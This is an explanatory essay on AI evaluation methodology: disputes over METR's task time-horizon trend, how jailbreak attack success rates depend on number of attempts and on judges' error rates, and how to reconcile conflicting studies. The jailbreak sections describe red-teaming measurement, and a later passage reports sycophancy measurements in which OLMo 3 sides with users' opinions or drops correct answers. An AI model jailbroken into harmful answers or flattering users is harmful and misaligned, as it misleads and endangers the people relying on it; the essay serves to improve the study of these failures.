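Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accepted METR's horizons but fitted a different trend to them. For 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than the month before, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. METR had reported that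 a sigmoid put the inflection point far in the future.

They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second analysis, a model's horizon is the product of two abilities that each follow a sigmoid over time:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without extended reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason before answering. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, with inflection points spaced out in time, keeps rising steeply until the last sigmoid levels off. A series of separate breakthroughs could therefore look like one steady exponential. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would do so on 6 June 2026.

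The proof shows that such a history is possible. The plateau comes from assuming that each ability follows a sigmoid and that no third ability arrives. Ge and colleagues say that they can't determine from the horizon data whether another breakthrough is coming, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. They present their own curve as evidence that the forecasts are fragile.

### Squared error in minutes or in logarithms

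METR saw no slowdown and Ge and colleagues saw one that had already started, largely because they measured the distance between curve and data on different scales. METR fitted its line by minimising squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the simple sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizon itself.

Take two of the models, GPT-3.5 with a horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-5 with 2 hours 17 minutes, and suppose that some curve predicts 5 minutes for the first and 112 minutes for the second:

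| Model | Measured | Predicted (invented) | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 min | 5 min | 20 | 5.30 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 112 min | 625 | 0.04 |

When a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by 18% counts about 30 times as much as missing GPT-3.5's by a factor of ten. When it is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, the tenfold miss counts about 130 times as much as the 18% miss. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose by roughly similar numbers of minutes, which the nearly straight middle of a sigmoid matches well. A fit in logarithms also has to match the early doublings, which an exponential does.

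Fitting the trend in minutes or in logarithms can be right, depending on how the measurement errors behave. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a two-hour horizon may be off by an hour or more, while a 30-second horizon is probably off by well under a minute. Minimising squared error in minutes assumes they are equally precise, so logarithms suit this dataset better, though someone who cares only about the near future could reasonably want a curve that follows the latest models closely.

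Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their simple sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, though they warn that the comparison isn't fair. The units must be square minutes, because an error of 27 square hours would mean a typical miss of more than five hours, longer than any horizon in the data. The sigmoid was bound to do well because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising this error, whereas METR's line was the best fit for a different error. The sigmoid also has one more parameter, and both scores come from the same 15 models used for fitting.

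These errors are weak evidence about the shape of growth. They also fitted the two-part formula with exponentials in place of sigmoids, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. That formula becomes a single exponential like METR's when the reasoning term is switched off, so it could not have done worse if they had fitted both by minimising squared error in minutes. They fitted it to the pass-or-fail results instead, so its error reflects the fitting method as well as the shape. A fairer comparison would fit each shape both ways and test the fits on models released afterwards.

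### Testing the sigmoid's ceiling

A sigmoid's ceiling is exactly twice its height at the inflection point, so the horizons METR measured around June 2025 indicate roughly where the simple sigmoid would level off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them passes through about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3 hours 26 minutes.

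The fitted curve need not pass through that point, but its small error limits how far away it can be. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 models means a total squared error of about 411 square minutes, so the curve can't be off by more than about 20 minutes for any model. It was therefore no higher than 2 hours 10 minutes at Grok 4's release. Because a sigmoid only rises, it was lower on 6 June. The ceiling is twice the curve's height on that date, so it has to be below about 4 hours 20 minutes.

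In December 2025, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so the result was consistent with a ceiling of three or four hours. In February 2026, eleven days after the date on the sigmoid paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

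These later figures come from the enlarged set of tasks, which gives somewhat longer horizons. Lee's rounded figure for GPT-5 is 3 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Raising the ceiling in proportion gives about 4.5 hours, or 5.7 at most. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is within that range, so this model alone doesn't quite rule out the ceiling. But its central estimate is more than twice the ceiling, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is about three times the ceiling. Within about three months, the estimates had passed the plateau that the simple sigmoid implied.

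A sigmoid's proportional growth rate at its inflection point is half what it was at the start. If the sigmoid were right, the doubling time by June 2025 should have been about twice as long as in the early years, but in METR's data it had become shorter.

The two-part analysis did better because its projections stay close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and level off only after that. METR's next major update, on 20 November, is therefore its first real test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on a task set that now includes much longer tasks. This is evidence against the forecast, although four and a half months is a short period and the times humans need for the new tasks are estimates.

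None of this excludes a sigmoid with a later inflection and a higher ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, explains that the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so before the curve bends, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as a reason not to fit a sigmoid, but it is an equally good reason not to treat the success of the exponential so far as evidence that the growth will continue.

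### Four curves that agree about the past

A Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 replaced METR's two steps with a single statistical model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The reanalysis found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

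The reanalysis then fitted four possible paths for ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two paths that can curve upwards, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their estimated scores for predicting unseen results differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them, and the average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four. But the path that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do.

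METR staff replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves probably wouldn't fit the early models. The objection was fair, since the first version used only models from the newer dataset. When the analyst added the older ones, the scores differed by at most about three points. But the early models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well, so analysts could also dispute whether a forecast should include them.

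### Two meanings of 80% success

The same reanalysis found that an "80% horizon" can mean two things, which it calls the typical and the marginal horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which the AI model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty drops to 80%. The marginal horizon is the length at which its average success rate on randomly chosen tasks of that length drops to 80%.

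If a model succeeds 99%, 80% and 20% of the time on three one-hour tasks, its typical 80% horizon is an hour, because it succeeds 80% of the time on the middle task. Its marginal 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds only 66% of the time on a task picked at random from the three. The hard task lowers the average more than the easy one can raise it, since success can't exceed 100%. At a 50% threshold these effects cancel out and the two definitions agree, but at 80% the horizons differed by about a factor of ten.

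The reanalysis first described METR's figure as roughly a typical horizon. METR staff objected that their curve is closer to a marginal one because it uses every attempt at tasks of a given length, whether easy or hard, and the analyst agreed. For one recent model, a METR staff member compared METR's estimate of 42 minutes with a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5. METR's estimate was therefore still far from the marginal horizon, even after the two sides had agreed on the definition.

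A statistician who works with METR suggested a partial explanation for the reanalysis's much lower 80% horizons. The statistician had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. One difference was that the statistician separated tasks that people had completed under timed conditions from those that no one had, while the reanalysis pooled them. Pooling made errors in guessing a task's length look like real variation in its difficulty, and greater variation lowers the marginal horizon. This can matter a great deal for long tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

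The marginal definition is the useful one for someone deciding whether to give an AI model a task of a certain length, because they don't know in advance whether the task is unusually hard. The typical definition shows what the model can do when the task isn't unusual. An "80% horizon" reported without a definition could mean either, and the difference between them can be larger than the gain from several months of progress.

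### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR's logistic curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used the same 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models, and fitted a single flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for all the models.

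The curve was close to straight overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI model. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach on task families that they had left out of the fitting. It predicted better, on all 12 of their measures, than a version of METR's curve with one slope for every AI model. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new horizons for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction changes little about estimates of what current systems can do.

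They don't challenge the exponential growth. They also estimate each AI model's ability directly, without converting it back into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of human time, which is what its axis shows. This distinction could become important as METR adds longer tasks, because the relation between time and difficulty may have other flat or steep stretches beyond a day that a straight-line fit would not reveal.

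They also found that running an AI model eight times on the same task is much less informative than testing it on eight tasks, because repeated attempts tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, METR's curve would predict that a model's runs on a given task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

### METR's own sensitivity checks

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much its estimates depend on modelling choices. One problem it describes was an error in METR's software, which until 3 March had included a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation) that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

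Other choices are matters of judgement. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost always pass very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. Barry changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its record improved, but the curve became steeper, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. The headline 50% horizon therefore depends too much on the shape of the curve.

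Barry tried ten or so alternatives, including curves that allow occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less. Opus 4.6 was near the limit of the test, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the right-hand end of its curve. The alternative that did best in cross-validation, which tests a fit on data left out of it, gave all AI models the same slope.

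Removing tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% on one and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry concludes that the high scores are probably genuine and that they show how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

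Errors in the human times also affect the result. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter on average than they look, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the inflation, Barry added more noise, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. Barry couldn't rule out any correction from zero to 60% for the leading models' 50% horizon.

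| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's estimate | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9h | over 2h |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 50m |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

Barry's view is that most reasonable choices leave the estimates inside METR's confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. Every 50% figure in the table is inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but the top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, so falling inside it shows little. The interval also accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of curve. Nearly all the alternative analyses lower the 50% horizon of the best models, which suggests that 12 hours was towards the high end of what the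 data supported.

The claim about tasks is better supported. Removing 34 public tasks changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, more than replacing the logistic curve did. Reanalysis also cannot supply the long tasks that the dataset lacks.

### How much the disagreements matter for a forecast

None of these researchers disputes that the horizons grew enormously, from seconds or minutes in the early models to hours in the recent ones. Even Ge and colleagues call the recent gains undeniable and question only whether growth is exponential or has become closer to a straight line. The open disputes are about the horizons of individual models, what the 80% horizon means and how long it is, and how horizons will change from here.

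A rough calculation shows how the first of these affects the last. Suppose that growth stays exponential from February 2026, and ask how long it takes to reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11h 59m (all tasks) | 27 months | 15 months |
| 7h 11m (private tasks) | 32 months | 18 months |

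Leaving out the public tasks delays the projected date of a 167-hour horizon by three to five months, and choosing the slower growth rate delays it by about a year. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition of 80% success has a similarly modest effect, because it lowers all the horizons together and barely changes the slope. In one scenario from the Bayesian reanalysis, with a target horizon of 125 years, the switch moved the expected date from June 2030 to April 2031, even though the horizons differed about tenfold. The shape of the curve matters most, because a curve that levels off below 167 hours never reaches that horizon.

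When the trend covers a short period, however, the estimate for the latest model also affects the growth rate. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 3 hours, came out six months before Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled every three months in between, and if it has one of 7 hours 11 minutes, the horizon doubled about every five months. Lee makes the same point about the apparent acceleration of early 2026, which might have been real or noise in one measurement.

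METR has since reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Besides longer tasks, METR tried some that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. For example, it asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in tasks that software can mark is therefore poor evidence about work that requires judgement, whichever curve an analyst fits.

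## Comparing attack success rates across jailbreak studies

METR's critics all worked from the same stored runs. Jailbreak studies rarely share that much. Two studies may use the same list of harmful requests, but each collects its own answers, allows its own number of attempts and scores the answers its own way. Each then reports an attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack drew an answer scored as harmful. Readers compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

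### What the rate is supposed to estimate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how a wider group of patients would fare. That probability depends on what counts as a harmful answer, what population the requests represent, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts they get.

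They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. First, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities. A new drug's two-year survival rate, for example, shouldn't be compared with an old drug's three-year rate. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. In practice, both studies must define success and combine attempts in the same way, and their requests must represent the same kinds of harm. The judge's errors must also not differ between the models or attacks compared.

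Studies that use the same list may still test different requests. HarmBench, a standard list, has 400 requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) used 100 of them, chosen in proportion to the list's categories of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 100 chosen at random, and *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a subset of 159.

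The requests used to test jailbreaks may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 requests that supposedly violate AI companies' usage policies, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably violate it in seven, and not violate it in two. A model that answers the harmless requests on such a list looks less safe than one that refuses them.

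Technical details also affect the success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one model in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

### One attempt or many

If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is

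1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

A study that allows one attempt would report a success rate of about 2%, and a study that counts a success if any of 50 attempts works would report about 64%. Both are correct, but the first measures how often a single attempt works, and the second measures how exposed the model is to someone who keeps trying.

Readers cannot convert a success rate per attempt into a success rate over many attempts, or the reverse, from the averages alone. Suppose a list has 100 requests and the average success rate per attempt is 2%. If every request has a 2% chance on each attempt, about 64 will succeed at least once within 50 attempts. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, but only two will succeed however many attempts the study allows.

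Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared jailbreak methods that had different numbers of attempts. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The rival produced one final answer per request, while the new method generated 392 and submitted the most promising one for scoring. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%.

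To see how much repetition mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected new answers under each of the study's 49 settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they previously had almost none, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into successes.

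They also sent unaltered requests from the 160-item list 50 times each, and 83% of these requests drew at least one answer that their judge scored as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an attack that gets 50 attempts should at least beat the plain request repeated 50 times.

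An attack's measured success rate also depends on which configuration is reported. Maple and colleagues ran nine configurations of one attack on a small model. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average one on 39.7%, while at least one of the nine succeeded on 88%. For another attack with 36 configurations, the best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average on 16%, while at least one succeeded on 100%. A paper that reports its own attack's best configuration next to a rival's default one therefore compares a maximum with something closer to an average.

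### When the judge's errors differ

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags as harmful, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If an attack's true success rate is p, then on average

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose p is 20% for two models and the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both. Its FPR is 0.05 for model A and 0.20 for model B, perhaps because B discusses a topic at length before declining to help.

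| Model | True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 22% |
| B | 20% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.20 × 80% = 16% | 34% |

B appears much more vulnerable, although the models are equally safe. Adding requests would not remove the false difference.

If the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for both models, the observed gap in attack success rate is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14 but keeps its direction. A more accurate judge can still rank the models incorrectly if its error rates differ between them.

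Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make equal attack success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

There is good evidence that judges' errors differ in this way. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that the attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. That comparison can't show which judge was wrong, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked judges against human labels of 6,642 answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, one judge was right 45% of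 the time about one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time about another's.

The paper's title refers to its finding that the judges did little better than chance on average. This finding applies only to difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded plain refusals, which are usually easy to recognise. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers and gives their share as 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

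A judge's errors can also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against 600 hand-labelled attempts. The judge agreed with people 89% of the time, but it missed 33% of the true successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The leaderboard calls a jailbreak universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% in biology, below the threshold. Ten biology jailbreaks for an older model did pass, so the misses are probably concentrated in certain kinds of answers. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cybersecurity.

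False positives inflate attack success rates much more when each request is attempted repeatedly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count an attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every answer was harmless. The same calculation gives about 30% for 36 attempts, so judge error may account for some of the 100% success rate that Maple and colleagues found across 36 configurations.

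### Two studies in which rankings changed

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests throughout. They scored the results in three ways: with a phrase search that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, with a trained classifier, and with an LLM judge that assesses whether an answer is specific and convincing. One family of attacks ranked first under the phrase search and the classifier but last under the LLM judge. The table shows that family's success rate and each model's average over all eight attacks, calculated from the published results.

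| Scoring | That family of attacks | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Classifier | 62.7% | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| LLM judge | 2.7% | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Much of that family's apparent success was scoring error. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers selected for the classifier and found that 31 merely restated the request. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 must have been restatements. The LLM judge was not always the strictest of the three, however, since for another attack it found a success rate of 37.3% and the classifier found no successes.

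In this study, the three models ranked in the same order under every scoring method, with Vicuna the most vulnerable, but the best attack depended on which scoring method was used.

Changing the number of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. When the first could generate up to 25 answers per request and the second only one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When both could generate up to five, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also reduced the first attack from five lines of search to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

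In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times. The success rate was 100% by the phrase search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the LLM judge. One of the researchers also read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. When each request was sent only once, all three methods had given 0%. If the LLM judge scored all 100 answers to each request, a false positive rate of only 0.7% could by itself produce a success rate of 50%. Given the informal reading, false positives are unlikely to explain the whole result, so repetition probably exposed some real failures.

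Nobody has validated this LLM judge against human labels, and the same model helped run some of the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary. The study shows that rankings can depend on the procedure, but it isn't a reliable guide to which attack is best.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had run five attacks and compared the success rate according to each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges all had to agree. They also repeated the comparison with a much smaller limit on attempts. These are the results for GPT-4o:

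| Attack | Own judge | All three judges | All three judges, fewer attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| B | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| C | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| D | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| E | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Attack A falls from first place to third when all three judges must agree, and attack D rises from fourth to first when attempts are limited as well. Most of the change in ranking comes from the stricter judging rule.

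Cross-checked rates can still differ from the true ones, because requiring agreement removes false positives but also discards real successes that even one judge misses. If three judges each had a TPR of 0.9 and made independent errors, all three would flag only 73% of the harmful answers. Judges can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

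A change of procedure can greatly alter the number of successful jailbreaks and still leave large differences between models. Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with expert guidance. For two of the models, they found 18 and 63 universal jailbreaks with the random method, and 231 and 385 with the expert-guided one. They found none for the other two models with either method.

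### Why studies keep evaluating unevenly

Beyer and colleagues want larger sets of requests and more consistent methods, but they also give the case for current practice. Strong attacks require a lot of computation. One common attack needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each request, so many university groups could not do the research if it required a large set. Small sets let researchers test ideas quickly, and 50 requests can be enough to reveal a large effect. Harmfulness is hard to define precisely, and LLM judges are the only practical way to score answers in bulk. Machine learning has progressed despite flawed measures before, as in image generation.

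Cost is a good reason to accept small samples, because a confidence interval can show their random error. It is a weaker reason to accept unequal judging, because rescoring stored answers costs little compared with running the attacks. A field may well progress over the years despite biased measurements, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose between two models now.

### Estimating and correcting judge error

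Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. If 80 of them are harmless, the sample can distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one of 20%, but not from one of 10%.

The simplest correction needs human labels only for flagged answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In the example, precision is 18/22 for model A and 18/34 for model B, so both corrected rates are 18%. The correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so the result is 18% instead of the true 20%. It is adequate for comparing two rates if the judge misses the same share of successes in each. In one case from the paper, the attack with the highest observed rate had the lowest after this correction.

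Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error. They have people label a sample of answers, estimate the TPR and FPR from it, and solve the earlier formula for p:

p = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 20%, and for model B (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 20%, so the false gap disappears.

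The correction adds uncertainty because the TPR and FPR are also estimates. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each model. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of error of about ±4 pp for A and ±9 pp for B, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other answers. The margin on the difference between the models is about ±10 pp, so a real gap of 5 pp would go undetected. When attacks seldom succeed, most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so it helps to label more harmless answers. Splitting B's 200 labels into 160 harmless and 40 harmful answers would reduce its margin to just under ±8 pp.

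Estimating the error rates once and using them for every model requires fewer labels, but it can distort the comparison between models. If the analyst applied A's error rates to B, B's corrected rate would be 34%, and the gap between the models would grow from 12 pp to 14 pp. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with biology exam questions. According to the answer key, one model was 4.8 pp more accurate than another. The judge's raw scores put it 12.7 pp behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 pp behind.

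No correction was reliable with a judge this poor. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave a difference of −0.2 pp, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 pp. This correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was only 0.09 for one of the models, so it magnified every error. Fiedler also tested a method that starts from the human-labelled average and refines it with the judge's scores, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimate of +14.9 pp was in the right direction but too high, and its interval excluded the true value.

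Best-of-many rates need a different check, because even with a small FPR, the chance of at least one false success grows with each attempt. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 harmless answers, its FPR could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate 50 independent attempts would produce a false success for about 78% of requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend reading the answers that the judge counted as successes. If the attack stops at its first flagged answer, 100 requests produce at most 100 answers to read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, because a later one may be a real success even if the first is a false alarm.

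## Finding out why two studies disagree

The published descriptions of two conflicting studies usually reveal several differences without showing which of them matters. If both teams cooperate, an analyst can find out by making the studies more alike, one step at a time, until the results converge:

1. Confirm that both studies make claims about the same quantity.
2. Match the items and the model versions.
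3. Exchange the raw answers.
4. Score each study's answers with the other study's rule.
5. Swap the remaining choices one at a time.

The easiest steps come first. Only the last step needs new answers from a model, unless the model versions differ. METR publishes its runs, so its critics could go almost straight to the analysis.

### What stored answers can settle

Sometimes checking what each study measured is enough to explain why they disagree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It tested OLMo 3, an open model, before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. On one benchmark, the rate at which the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected fell from 78.4% to 67.9%. On another, the rate at which it sided with the user's opinion rose from 71.6% to 93.5%. Two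 teams that each used one of these benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about whether the training made the model more sycophantic. Rescoring wouldn't reconcile their results, because they would have measured different behaviour.

If both studies measure the same quantity, the analyst can compare their results on the items they share. If the gap disappears on those items, it came from the choice of items.

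Raw answers let an analyst compare two studies item by item, which is much more sensitive than comparing their averages. Suppose two teams score 80% and 77% on the same 1,000 items. If the analyst treats the scores as independent samples, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But if the teams' results differ on just 50 items, with 40 favouring one team and 10 the other, the standard error of the gap is about √50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points, and the gap is more than four times that. The runs therefore differ systematically, and the analyst has only 50 pairs of replies to read to look for the cause.

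Each team's answers should be rescored with the other team's rule. If applying team A's rule to team B's answers gives roughly A's published score, the scoring rule explains the gap. If it gives roughly B's published score, the gap comes from how the teams collected the answers. Often the result falls in between, or the two rescorings point to different causes, because the scoring and collection choices interact.

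### Why the order of swapping matters

In this invented example, team A limits replies to 256 tokens and accepts only a number that follows the words "The answer is". Team B allows 2,048 tokens and takes the last number in the reply. Team A reports 60% and team B reports 90%.

| | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The answer is" | 60% (team A) | 62% |
| Last number | 64% | 90% (team B) |

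The model solves easy problems briefly and ends with the expected phrase, so every combination of length limit and reading rule counts those solutions. Its solutions to hard problems are long and end without that phrase. A short limit cuts them off, and a strict reading rule misses their answers even when they finish. Raising the limit or loosening the rule alone therefore adds almost nothing to the score.

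An analyst who starts from team A's set-up and changes the reading rule first sees a gain of 4 pp, then a gain of 26 pp from the token limit. An analyst who changes the limit first sees a gain of 2 pp, then 28 pp from the reading rule. They would blame different choices for most of the same 30-point gap. The interaction is

90 − 62 − 64 + 60 = 24 pp

so 24 of the 30 points appear only when both choices change. Averaging over the two orders assigns 16 pp to the reading rule and 14 pp to the limit. These figures add up correctly, but they hide the fact that neither change does much alone, so it's better to publish all four cells. If the teams differ only in these two choices, the table needs no new runs, because its columns are the two sets of stored answers and its rows are two ways of scoring them.

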